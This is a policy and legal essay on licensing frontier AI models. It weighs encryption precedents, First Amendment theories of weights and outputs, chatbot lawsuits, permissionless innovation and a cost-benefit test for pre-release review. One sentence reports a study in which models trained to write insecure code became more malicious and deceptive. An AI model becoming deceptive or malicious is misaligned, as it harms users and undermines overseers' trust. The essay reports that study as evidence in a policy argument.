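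Businesses had been pressing for looser export controls for longer. American companies could generally export only weak encryption, with 40-bit keys, while foreign rivals sold stronger products. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, cracked a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The National Association of Manufacturers joined the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch in a brief in Bernstein's case. But companies had been careful about criticising the controls in public. A 1996 report by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recorded vendors' complaints that they had reason to hide their dissatisfaction from the officials who decided on their licences.

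The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that Bernstein's case was dismissed after the government had changed the rules, although Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with him. This matters for AI because the case left no binding precedent and no agreement that limited later administrations. The executive loosened its own regulation and could tighten it again. In 2026, Washington used an export directive, among other tools, on AI model releases.

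### How far AI models resemble encryption

Opponents of AI licensing cite the encryption cases to argue that publishing model weights is protected expression. They also argue that Washington's earlier attempt to license software hurt American firms and researchers and failed to stop the software's spread. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, also points to the history of open-source software. It cites an estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source, though it concedes that this history is no guarantee for open-weight AI.

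The legal argument is harder to apply to model weights because people cannot easily read them. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages, and a trained person could follow it. The weights of a large model are billions of numbers, and Rozenshtein observes that a skilled engineer cannot tell what they mean by looking at them. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a survey of policy options from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, quotes a reply from the Abundance Institute, which argues that weights communicate information to a computer, as object code does. That comparison puts weights in the same category as object code, on which Judge Fletcher gave no opinion. Critics of licensing can still point to *Corley*, where the judges accepted that experts read object code, and to researchers who study weights to learn how models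 work. But the exemption for books would not help them, because at 3,000 characters a page, the weights of a model with 70 billion of them would fill more than 90 million pages.

Nobody could recall Zimmermann's program or DeCSS once they were published, and nobody can recall open weights. Before publication, though, a model is easier to contain, because a company can keep its weights on guarded servers, while a mathematician can carry an encryption method in his head. Critics take the failure to contain encryption as proof that such controls are futile. Judges have drawn the opposite conclusion, citing the speed and permanence of copying as a reason to allow the ban in *Corley* and to keep the files offline in the gun case until the lawsuit ended. This reasoning favours licensing laws that control models before release and gives little support to control afterwards.

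For now, licensing is also more practical for AI than it was for encryption, because fewer developers can build a frontier model. A capable student could write strong encryption, and companies outside the United States sold it. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms that could afford a frontier model, few enough for a regulator to find. Foreign developers are harder to reach. NTIA warns that if other capable countries do not restrict open weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does, and Chinese companies have already published strong open-weight models. Licensing American developers would therefore protect only against abilities that foreign open-weight models do not yet have.

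An encryption program does one thing when it runs, so an official could know exactly what he was licensing. A general-purpose model can draft a sermon or find a flaw in a bank's software, and its developer may not know everything it can do. That strengthens the case for testing it, but it also means that refusing a license restricts more lawful expression, because the refusal blocks the model's harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

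The critics' strongest argument concerns the harm that officials predicted. Strong encryption spread after 2000, and investigators do encounter phones and messages they cannot read. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then paid an outside party to break in. But intelligence agencies kept many other ways to collect information, and online banking and shopping came to depend on the technology that the US government had tried to restrict. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on the weak keys that programmers had once included to satisfy the export rules.

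One mistaken forecast is weak evidence about the next technology, and the dangers differ in kind. Encryption can hide a plot, whereas people fear that an AI model could give a plotter skills he lacks. In *Bernstein* the government did not claim that publishing the code would directly and immediately endanger the country. Officials who license AI models might well make that claim, and a court that followed *Junger* would ask for evidence that the danger was real. No appeals court made the government produce such evidence about encryption, because the rules changed first.

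## Are model weights, training runs and outputs protected speech?

In the encryption cases, people had written the disputed programs and others could read them. In a frontier model, that is true only of the source code, which engineers write. A training run produces the weights, and the code and weights together produce an output when a customer asks a question. A licence to train restricts the run, a licence to release restricts access to the weights, and either one reduces the outputs that people can read. A court could protect the code, the run, the weights or the outputs without protecting the other three.

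### Source code

Source code has the best claim to protection, but a licensing law can mostly avoid regulating it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that train and run models, because engineers write them in a readable language and discuss them with each other. They think a company's private code may get less protection than an academic's. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), a challenge to the copyright statute that the studios had used against DeCSS, the government conceded that code is expressive if someone writes it for others to read. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) points out that the government still won because the statute regulated what the code did.

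A legislature could require a licence for every frontier model and still let researchers publish any source code. Establishing that source code is protected speech would therefore do little for a developer who wants to release weights.

### Weights

Rozenshtein argues against protecting weights as speech because people share them so that a computer can run the model, and seldom to explain an idea to each other. He anticipates the objection that the First Amendment may well protect scientific data, even when it means little to the eye, as with the raw readings of a seismograph. He replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and seldom to describe the world.

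*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) also applies the Supreme Court's test for conduct that carries a message. The person must intend to convey a particular message, and the audience must be likely to understand it. The paper argues that weights fail both parts because nobody writes them by hand and nobody can read them. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classes sharing weights as conduct.

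Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If someone published weights to protest AI regulation, a court would apply the draft-card test. A ban might also stop people from using a model at all, which could violate their rights as a ban on selling a video game would. He considers this second problem small because most users reach a model over the internet and never need the weights. This is a good defence of a ban on open-weight models, but not of a licensing law that covers every kind of release, because refusing a licence would also keep users from the hosted version.

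Paradis (2024), a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, replied to Salib and colleagues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He argues that a language model's weights are data that encode a vast body of "pure speech". He compares them to the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, which people can't read but which carry music and words that the law protects. Expression doesn't need to convey a distinct idea to be protected, since the Supreme Court also protects music and nonsense. And weights can carry a point of view, he says, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC. Unlike Mark and Scher, Paradis would protect algorithms less than weights, because he regards algorithms as instructions, and appeals courts have given governments considerable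 room to restrict instructions for making drugs or evading tax.

The compact disc comparison is weaker than it looks, because a CD player reproduces a recorded song, while a person who downloads weights gets a means of writing new text. Paradis concedes that a model abstracts its training text far more than ordinary compression does, but replies that existing doctrine gives no reason why this should matter. His example of a model trained on one news channel is more persuasive, and a court might well protect such a model as its maker's expression. The maker's viewpoint is harder to find in a frontier model trained on text from all sides, especially when the company disclaims the model's output. Atkinson and colleagues note, for example, that Google tells its business customers that Gemini's suggestions don't represent Google's views.

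Paradis also concludes too quickly that "pure speech" gets strict scrutiny. A rock concert is pure speech, but in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) the Supreme Court let New York control the volume of concerts in Central Park under a milder test, because the city's rule had nothing to do with what the bands played. If weights were speech, a rule about how securely a company must store them would probably face the same milder test.

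### Training runs

Paradis's best evidence is the choices people make before training starts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media platform engages in expression when it presents a curated compilation of others' speech, even if it uses algorithms to do so. AI developers choose which texts to train on and how heavily to weight them, and Paradis argues that courts should protect these choices as editorial judgment. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) see some merit in this argument but worry that the same reasoning would protect too much. Hiring and firing also affect what a newspaper prints, yet nobody thinks the First Amendment should protect every personnel decision.

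A platform shows its users the posts it has selected, but a developer doesn't show its customers the training texts, and a lot of processing separates the choice of those texts from the model's answers. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, writes in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that GPT-3 derived its own rules from text equivalent to about ninety million novels. Developers then ask people to rate the model's answers and use the ratings to adjust it, which he compares to teaching good values to an unruly child. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, asked in a separate opinion whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves moderation to an AI tool. Her question counts against Paradis's reading of the case, though she did not answer it.

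A licence to train could avoid the editorial question. If a company needs one because its run exceeds a compute threshold, and gets it by showing that it can protect the weights from theft, officials would not have to examine the training data. An official who reviewed the data for political balance would be doing an editor's job, and courts would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny.

Developers would still have an argument against a compute threshold. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 11 publishers paid it in 1974. The justices distrusted a burden that fell on so few, and a compute threshold would also burden only a few companies. But Minnesota could not explain why it had singled out large newspapers, while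 a legislature could say that the largest models have the most dangerous abilities. It would need evidence for that, and Ball and Ramakrishnan found none for the usual threshold.

Several appeals courts have held that people may film the police in public, because the recording lets them speak later. Volokh and colleagues use these rulings to argue for protecting people who write with AI. A developer could try to stretch the rulings to cover training, where readers' rights seem remote because nobody is reading anything yet. But a training run produces a general-purpose tool, rather than a particular recording that someone means to show.

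### Outputs and the people who read them

Outputs look more like speech than any other part of an AI system, but it is hard to say whose speech they are. A program has no constitutional rights, so its words are protected only if some person's rights are at stake. Volokh and colleagues consider the companies that make the models, the users who read the answers and the users who write with them. They find the companies' claim uncertain, since a company neither writes nor sees most of what its model produces. They put most weight on readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda mailed from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressees rather than any rights of the foreign senders. Americans likewise have a right to read Aristotle, though he has no constitutional rights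 today. Users' own speech is also at stake when they research and draft what they want to say with a model, much as it is when they use a camera.

Salib denies that outputs are anyone's protected speech. He and his two co-authors on the safety-law article give the example of a chatbot that names Paul as the best Beatle, when the user and everyone at OpenAI may disagree. Users ask a model questions to get something other than their own thoughts, so the answer is no more their speech than a friend's answer would be. It isn't the developer's speech either, just as a child's remarks aren't the parents' speech. Corporate ownership doesn't make the output protected, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, and none of them is speaking.

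Salib still gives outputs some protection, because the First Amendment partly protects reading, as an input to speech, and models, as tools for producing it. He says courts should apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict a tool for speaking, but require only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason for laws that restrict only what people can listen to.

Salib and Volokh therefore disagree mainly about how much protection readers get when the author has no rights. Salib's lenient standard for listeners resembles the one in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Court deferred to the government because Congress has unusually broad power over who may enter the country. A law about what Americans may read on their own computers is closer to the postal law in *Lamont*, so Volokh is more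 persuasive on this point. Salib's case for intermediate scrutiny is stronger because it rests on ordinary law about loudspeakers and theatres.

Atkinson and colleagues go further than Salib. They argue that speech requires a human who intends to communicate, and that people have no right to receive what isn't speech. A person may find profound meaning in the shape of a rock in a park, but the city can still remove the rock. Doorbells and smoke alarms also convey information, but no one calls them speakers. The argument explains why a meaningful object isn't always speech. But if nobody has a right to read what a model writes, it is hard to see what would stop a law that forbade chatbots to criticise the President. Salib and colleagues accept that courts would rightly strike down such a law.

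Mark and Scher take a position between these. They expect courts to protect outputs as human speech amplified by a tool, even when the tool surprises its user, but to refuse the model itself any rights. Aswad's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026) describes scholars as still divided on the matter. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that outputs are speech and that the alternative, letting the government decide what AI may tell people, is plainly worse.

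### What courts have said about chatbots

Megan Garcia brought the leading case after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the developer, Character Technologies, and Google for wrongful death and other harms. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court for central Florida, refused. "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech," she wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News.

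The title of a note by the law firm Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), makes the order sound more final than it was. The Free Speech Center reported that Judge Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The company could still show later that it was. She also ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", which is the theory Volokh and colleagues prefer.

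Critics thought she had been too quick. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls her doubt unfortunate, and FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in a brief that she had broken with an established First Amendment tradition. The parties settled before any appeals court could decide whether she was right, so the case binds no other judge.

The critics can point to older cases about books and games. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters had relied on an encyclopedia, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit would not let them sue the publisher as the maker of a defective product, reasoning that a book's binding is a product but the ideas in it are not. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* applies this reasoning to chatbots and cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. It also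 accepts that the First Amendment may treat a model differently when it acts in the world as an agent.

In June 2026, by contrast, a judge rejected Meta and YouTube's argument that the First Amendment barred a California jury's verdict holding them liable for harm to a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge upheld the verdict because the harm came from the platforms' design, regardless of the content they carried. The judge read *Moody* as a case about content that did not decide the question of design. Meta says it expects to win on appeal. Lawyers suing AI companies will want to use this distinction, but a chatbot's design is largely a tendency to produce some words and avoid others, so separating design from content will be harder.

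The question was before a federal court again in October 2026. A widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University told the court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a shield (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

All of these suits seek damages after an injury. A court that let Garcia's claim proceed would not have approved a permit system, because a jury in her case would have considered one set of conversations and one death. The rulings are relevant to licensing mainly on the threshold question of whether outputs are speech. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that if outputs are speech, a law requiring a licence before release may be a prior restraint.

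### A test for biological weapons

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to release a frontier model until an official certifies that it has passed a safety test. In the test, experts try every prompt they can think of, and the model fails if it gives them detailed, usable help in making a biological weapon. Salib and colleagues defended a similar requirement in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill of 2024, although that bill would have let developers certify their own models. The table applies five views to the stricter, hypothetical law. Paradis, Volokh and Atkinson did not write about this exact law, so their rows extend their reasoning to it.

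| View | Does the First Amendment cover the model? | Is the rule content-neutral? | Scrutiny and likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and colleagues | No, because no human intended the outputs | The question does not arise | The lenient review that ordinary business rules get; the law stands |
| Salib and colleagues | Only as a tool for speech and a source for listeners | Yes, because it targets what the model can do | Intermediate scrutiny or less; the law stands |
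| Mark and Scher | Weights no, outputs yes | Probably not, where the test looks at written instructions | Strict scrutiny; a tightly drawn law could survive |
| Volokh and colleagues | Yes, through users and perhaps makers | No, because it singles out a subject | Strict scrutiny unless an existing exception applies; uncertain |
| Paradis | Yes, because weights are pure speech | He would apply strict scrutiny in any case | The law is in danger; a rule against the dangerous outputs alone is safer |

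Salib and colleagues compare the statute to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning an effigy. But a fire marshal can enforce that ban without considering whom the effigy represents, while the examiner in this test has to read the model's answers and judge what they explain. *Holder*, the case about legal training for terrorist groups, is therefore a problem for their comparison. The Supreme Court refused the government's request to apply the draft-card test in that case because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they told the groups. A court that treats outputs as speech would probably refuse to apply it here for the same reason. The statute could still survive, since the government won *Holder* under the more demanding test.

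The comparison with fire works better for other things a model can do. A model that designs a dangerous protein or operates laboratory equipment has an effect whether or not anyone understands its output, just as DeCSS did when it unlocked a disc. A careful drafter might write separate tests for what a model explains and what it does, so that the second test would survive if a court struck down the first.

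Mark and Scher want courts to treat safety testing as a regulation of conduct, but they raise a good objection to this view. Current models produce almost only text, and developers don't fully understand what else changes when they train a behaviour out of a model. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models sometimes became more malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. A safety requirement might also accidentally shift the political opinions a model expresses. Developers could complain about that, though an unintended side effect doesn't normally make a law content-based.

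Preventing a man-made epidemic is plainly a compelling interest under strict scrutiny, but it is harder to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to that interest. Mark and Scher cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and said that narrow tailoring need not be perfect. They suggest basing the test on the risk frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published. A developer would answer that the statute withholds an entire model because of a few of its answers, when Congress could have required a filter. That reply is strong for a model on a company's servers but weaker for an open-weight model, because users can remove the filter. The government therefore has a better case for refusing a licence to an open-weight model.

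Defenders of the statute could also argue that courts already leave some criminal instructions unprotected. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI developer would not concede this, and many people who ask a model about pathogens are students or doctors.

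If a court treats releasing a model as speech, a content-based permit rule must include the *Freedman* safeguards as well as pass the right level of scrutiny. Mark and Scher think an approval process can provide these safeguards because it has set criteria and ends in a decision. They warn that an outright moratorium on development would come much closer to a classic prior restraint.

### A test for misinformation

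If Congress kept the statute but replaced the biological test with one for "misinformation", a model would fail for too often giving answers that the official considered false or misleading. The question of coverage would not change, since the weights and outputs would be the same kind of thing as before. But the official would now have to decide what is true about vaccines, elections or climate change.

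Most of the views that would allow the biological test count against this one. Volokh and colleagues argue that the First Amendment should forbid, for example, a law restricting AI output about abortion or climate change, even if the law looks neutral between opinions. Mark and Scher find no precedent for restricting speech because it is misinformation. They cite *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor. Four of the six justices in the majority rejected a general rule that false statements are unprotected.

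Even the milder test that Salib favours would probably defeat the statute. Misinformation does its harm when people read and believe it, so the government's aim would be to suppress expression. Salib expects rules on deadly outputs to survive most easily, rules on false outputs to need more careful drafting, and rules on bigoted outputs to face the biggest challenges. The statute would clearly survive under only one of the five positions, that of Atkinson and colleagues. They present the power to control misinformation as an advantage of their theory, but many judges would see it as a reason to reject the theory.

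A narrower rule could fare better under the First Amendment. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that AI output is probably protected but that established exceptions such as defamation still apply. Fraud is another such exception, so Congress could plausibly require a developer to show that its model won't impersonate a customer's bank. Letting an official refuse any model that poses "an unreasonable risk to public safety" would be riskier, because that phrase could cover a disputed claim about vaccines as well as instructions for a weapon.

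## What is the case for permissionless innovation, and what answers it?

A licensing law could survive every First Amendment challenge and still be bad policy if it prevented more good than harm. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for more than a decade that such rules usually do. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he describes permissionless innovation as freedom applied to technology and calls the opposite policy "mother, may I". This policy, usually called the precautionary principle, keeps a new technology off the market until someone shows that it is safe.

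Thierer's main idea in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) is that the government should presume a new AI product innocent, as criminal law does a defendant, and let people sell it until there is evidence against it. He argues that people have to learn by trial and error because nobody can predict which uses of a technology will turn out valuable or dangerous, and that requiring permits prevents the trials as well as the errors. The losses are also hard to see, because no one campaigns for a product or a company that never existed.

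To deal with harm, Thierer would rely on consumer-protection agencies that can recall products, lawsuits, private technical standards and "soft law", meaning guidelines that officials and companies agree on without legal force. If an AI-controlled appliance injured its buyers, an agency could recall it and the buyers could sue. These remedies don't suit open-weight models, which no one can take back after release.

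### The internet as evidence

Thierer's main evidence is a comparison between two periods of American communications policy. For most of the twentieth century, broadcasters needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was supposed to serve the public interest. In the 1950s, the FCC's station-licensing rules kept a new television network, DuMont, from becoming a national rival to the established ones. A fourth national network, Fox, did not arrive until the 1980s. When an economist told the FCC in 1959 that it should auction the airwaves, the audience laughed, and auctions began only in the 1990s. Thierer says the computing industry, by contrast, was "born free". It had no such regulator, so Steve Jobs and Bill Gates could launch a new machine or program without asking permission.

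In the 1990s, Washington extended that freedom to the internet. The Clinton administration opened the network to commerce. Congress mostly left it out of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, though Section 230 protected websites from liability for what their users posted. In July 1997 the White House published a framework under which private companies would lead and governments would avoid unnecessary rules. By 2021 the digital economy produced 10.3% of American GDP and employed eight million people. The R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* compares the United States with Europe, which it says had about as much talent when the race began. Eighteen of the 25 largest digital companies are now American, and the United States has 75% by value of the world's "unicorns", private start-ups worth over $1 billion, against Europe's 3%.

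This history is good evidence that an industry can grow very fast without permits, and that a licensing agency can shut out newcomers for decades. It is much weaker evidence that the lack of permits put America ahead. Europe didn't license websites either, and in 2000 the European Union forbade its members to require prior authorisation for online services, so something else must explain most of the gap. Thierer's policy relies on companies answering for harm afterwards, yet he gives much of the credit to Section 230, which excused websites from much of that responsibility.

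People could recover from most of the internet's early failures. A bad online shop lost its investors' money and closed. In their essay on AI governance, *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock accept the lesson of the 1990s that a hands-off policy can work when failures are recoverable. They contrast that policy with a 1992 law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made obsolete. But they doubt that anyone would extend the lesson to private ownership of nuclear weapons.

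### Delay and protected incumbents

If an official takes three months to approve a model, its users go without it for three months. Thierer says refusing permission leads to lost products, higher prices, fewer jobs and slower growth, and economists have tried to measure such losses for medicines. Supporters of licensing can answer that a statute could set a short deadline and let officials test the model while the company finishes its own tests. A deadline helps only if the agency has enough engineers, because an overworked reviewer can refuse on the last day, or ask for more data and restart the deadline.

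Developers also face delay without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to limit the release of another. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told Fortune (2026) that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that companies couldn't plan. A statutory licence might delay developers less than these interventions did, but it would still delay them more than the policy Thierer wants, under which officials could neither require a licence nor intervene in these ways.

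Thierer's FCC history is also the background to the charge that licences protect big companies from competition. Critics can point to Microsoft. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Smith wanted a federal AI agency, with rules resembling the anti-fraud duties of banks. That September, Smith's (2023) written testimony to the Senate praised a bipartisan outline for AI law that included licensing. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* mentions "bootleggers and Baptists", the economists' phrase for an alliance between people who profit from a law and people who support it on principle. Both groups liked laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, which increased the bootleggers' sales.

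A company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong, and the charge has two better replies. The first is that the FCC had a limited number of channels, so licensing one company meant refusing another, whereas an AI agency could license every applicant who passed. The second is that a developer that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can probably afford the paperwork. But an entrant that had just caught up would have to wait for a review while its established rival was already selling its model. A legislature could reduce the rival's advantage by exempting any model no more capable than those on sale.

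### Unlicensed training at home and abroad

Requiring a licence to train AI models does little unless officials can find the people who train without one. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports Thierer's warning that finding them would take "Orwellian" surveillance. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that inspectors can track uranium because it is scarce, hard to handle and useful for few things, whereas computers and data are everywhere and have countless lawful uses. Inspectors would have to look at what people were doing with them, and scientists who feared for their trade secrets might give up useful research.

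Thierer was mainly attacking a larger scheme than an American licence, namely the surveillance discussed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that could stop destructive acts anywhere in the world. A regulator of frontier training could monitor much less. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, points out that the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories and that frontier training needs huge data centres. The owners of those data centres could report very large computing jobs, much as banks report large cash deposits.

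Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, doubts that monitoring data centres would be enough. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that gamers own more computing capacity than AI companies use, on the same kind of chip, and that volunteers could link their machines to train a model together. He cites early research on this kind of training, but no frontier model built this way.

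Falling compute requirements are a more serious problem for the regulator. Suppose the computation needed to reach some dangerous ability halves every year. After ten years it takes about a thousandth as much. To keep controlling that ability, a government would have to lower its compute threshold a thousandfold and inspect far more computers. Requiring a licence to release a model avoids much of this problem because a developer who wants customers has to tell them the model exists. But it wouldn't catch someone who trained a model in secret to misuse it.

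Thierer expects foreign governments to ignore any limits. He argues that no major power will agree to hold back while it suspects its rivals of pressing ahead. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. The article in Common Dreams replies that states have solved such problems before, citing the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which came with inspections. It adds that the United States has never offered China an AI agreement that either side could verify. Thierer grants that the world's nuclear weapons fell from over 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000. But he says nobody can tell how much of this was due to treaties and how much to the cost of the weapons, and software costs almost nothing to copy.

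Without an agreement, an American licence would mainly provide time to prepare. A few months could help a lot if software companies used them to repair the flaws that a new model can find, but the delay would achieve little if nobody prepared.

### Howard's objection: who gets the full model?

Howard's essay began as a critical review of the 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. He takes the possibility of extremely powerful AI seriously. He thinks licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but could wreck the society it was meant to protect if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

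Howard argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model. A regulator who demands a guarantee can therefore approve only a restricted service, such as a chat window, and never the model's weights. The developer's own staff keep the unrestricted model. They can retrain it, examine how it works and use it to build the next one, so their lead over everyone else grows. He expects outsiders who want the same power to steal the weights, bribe employees or look for jobs at the companies and the licensing agency. An unelected board decides who may build a competing model, and he thinks it could become the most powerful group in the world. Other critics call this prospect technocratic authoritarianism, meaning rule by experts and companies whom voters can't remove.

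Howard would instead spread the technology widely through open-weight models and regulate how people use it. Companies that connect AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection and, in some cases, pass safety checks. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he considers a big job but a smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

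The burden on open-weight developers is the most immediate part of his case. Truth on the Market (2025) describes small firms combining open and commercial models to build specialised models, language tools and services for citizens. When Howard wrote in 2023, the best open models were about as good as the cheaper commercial ones, so a licence limited to the frontier would not have applied to them. But an open model at the frontier would fail a test that required control over later use, even if it were an exact copy of an approved commercial model. Many supporters of licensing accept that result, though they could soften it by assessing how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

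Howard's faith in wide access comes from software, where many people look for flaws and someone publishes a fix. This works well when computers can install the fix within days. A population exposed to a new virus has to wait for scientists to develop a vaccine and then for factories to make it. His argument is therefore more convincing about hacking than about biological weapons.

He also says that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That is hard to reconcile with his own prediction that people will steal the weights. The risk of theft is one of the white paper's reasons for licensing training as well as release.

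Companies would concentrate power to some extent without any licence. Howard himself lists other causes, such as Google's store of data and its own chips. A licence would add a legal barrier to entry and give officials power over every company behind it. Thierer's broadcasting history is the best evidence that officials would use this power for other ends. FCC regulators practised "regulation by raised eyebrow", hinting at trouble until a licensed station changed its programmes. The Common Dreams article supports licensing but concedes the danger. It insists that no administration may use a licence to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to AI models, though it proposes no safeguard.

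Howard also believed there was plenty of time to wait and learn, and cited a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Three years later, Winter and Bullock started from what they called a real possibility that it would arrive within ten years. They still reject a licensing system like the one for drugs, at least for now. They would spend heavily on expert staff, secure testing and flexible legal powers, so that the government could act competently if a severe danger appeared. This answers part of Howard's objection, because officials would have less control over companies in the meantime. But it also means that nobody would be responsible for deciding whether to approve a dangerous model if it arrived before the government was ready.

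### Harms that nobody can pay for

Supporters of licensing argue mainly that society cannot rely on learning from mistakes when they are irreversible. Bostrom wrote that our approach to risks of human extinction "cannot be one of trial-and-error", because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Similar reasoning applies to lesser disasters that people would survive but could not undo, such as an engineered epidemic.

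Lawsuits also fail to deter a company that can't pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a model that does $1 trillion of damage. The courts can take only the $10 billion, or 1% of the damage, so the owners have too little reason to spend money on safety. Limited liability makes the problem worse, since shareholders can never lose more than they invested. Most of the victims would be people who had never bought the product or agreed to the risk.

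The article in Common Dreams applies this argument to the stock market. According to press reports it cites, Anthropic is preparing to raise more than $100 billion by selling shares to the public, at a valuation near $2 trillion, and its draft prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The article calls on Congress to postpone the sale, and any by OpenAI or other frontier developers, until it has created a licensing system. The system would require insurance, compensation funds, independent evaluation of each model before release, and an authority that could stop training regardless of the company's contracts. Companies that are already public, such as Alphabet and Meta, would also need a licence for their frontier work.

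The article gives political as well as financial reasons for acting before the share sale. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years and can't cancel about 80% of it. Investors would lose money if the company stopped to deal with a danger, and once pension funds held the shares, millions of households would have a stake in opposing any slowdown. This is a good argument for acting soon but a weaker argument that a licence would work, and delaying the sale would not stop a private company from training or releasing a model in the meantime. The article also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimates a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That is a personal judgment, and Congress can't work out from it how much of the danger a licence would remove.

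A critic of licensing can propose compulsory insurance instead. An insurer would charge a careless developer more, and no official would decide which models people may use. This could work for a $10 billion accident, but it is less plausible for losses larger than insurers can pay, and it can't compensate people who are killed.

Thierer's position leaves some room for this argument. In a 2020 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he accepted that genuine existential threats would still need binding law. In his 2023 study, he wrote that armed autonomous robots were "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" risks that might need some precaution. He disputes that AI models in general belong in that class, and complains that people use "existential risk" far too loosely. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the danger from frontier models is concrete enough, and who has to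 prove it, than about principle.

Some advocates of precaution try to avoid the question of proof by treating extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock find the argument sound in theory but of little help. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefit could be infinite too. Slowing research in democracies might not reduce the total risk if authoritarian states carried on.

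### What a review would have to achieve

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the estimates. Every number in it is illustrative. A review before release is worth its delay if p × d × H is greater than B × T, where:

- p is the chance that releasing the model without a review leads to a catastrophe;
- d is the share of such catastrophes that the review would prevent;
- H is the size of the harm in dollars;
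- B is the benefit the model brings each month;
- T is the delay in months.

If a model brings $1 billion of benefit a month, a review that delays it by three months costs $3 billion. Suppose the review catches half of all catastrophes, and p is the probability of a catastrophe without it. If the catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, the review saves p × $50 billion on average, so it is worth the cost when p is above 6%. If the harm is $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.6%. A slower or less effective review needs a higher p to justify it, as the table shows.

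| Delay and effectiveness | Lowest p that justifies review, harm of $100bn | Lowest p that justifies review, harm of $1tn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, catches half | 6% | 0.6% |
| 12 months, catches half | 24% | 2.4% |
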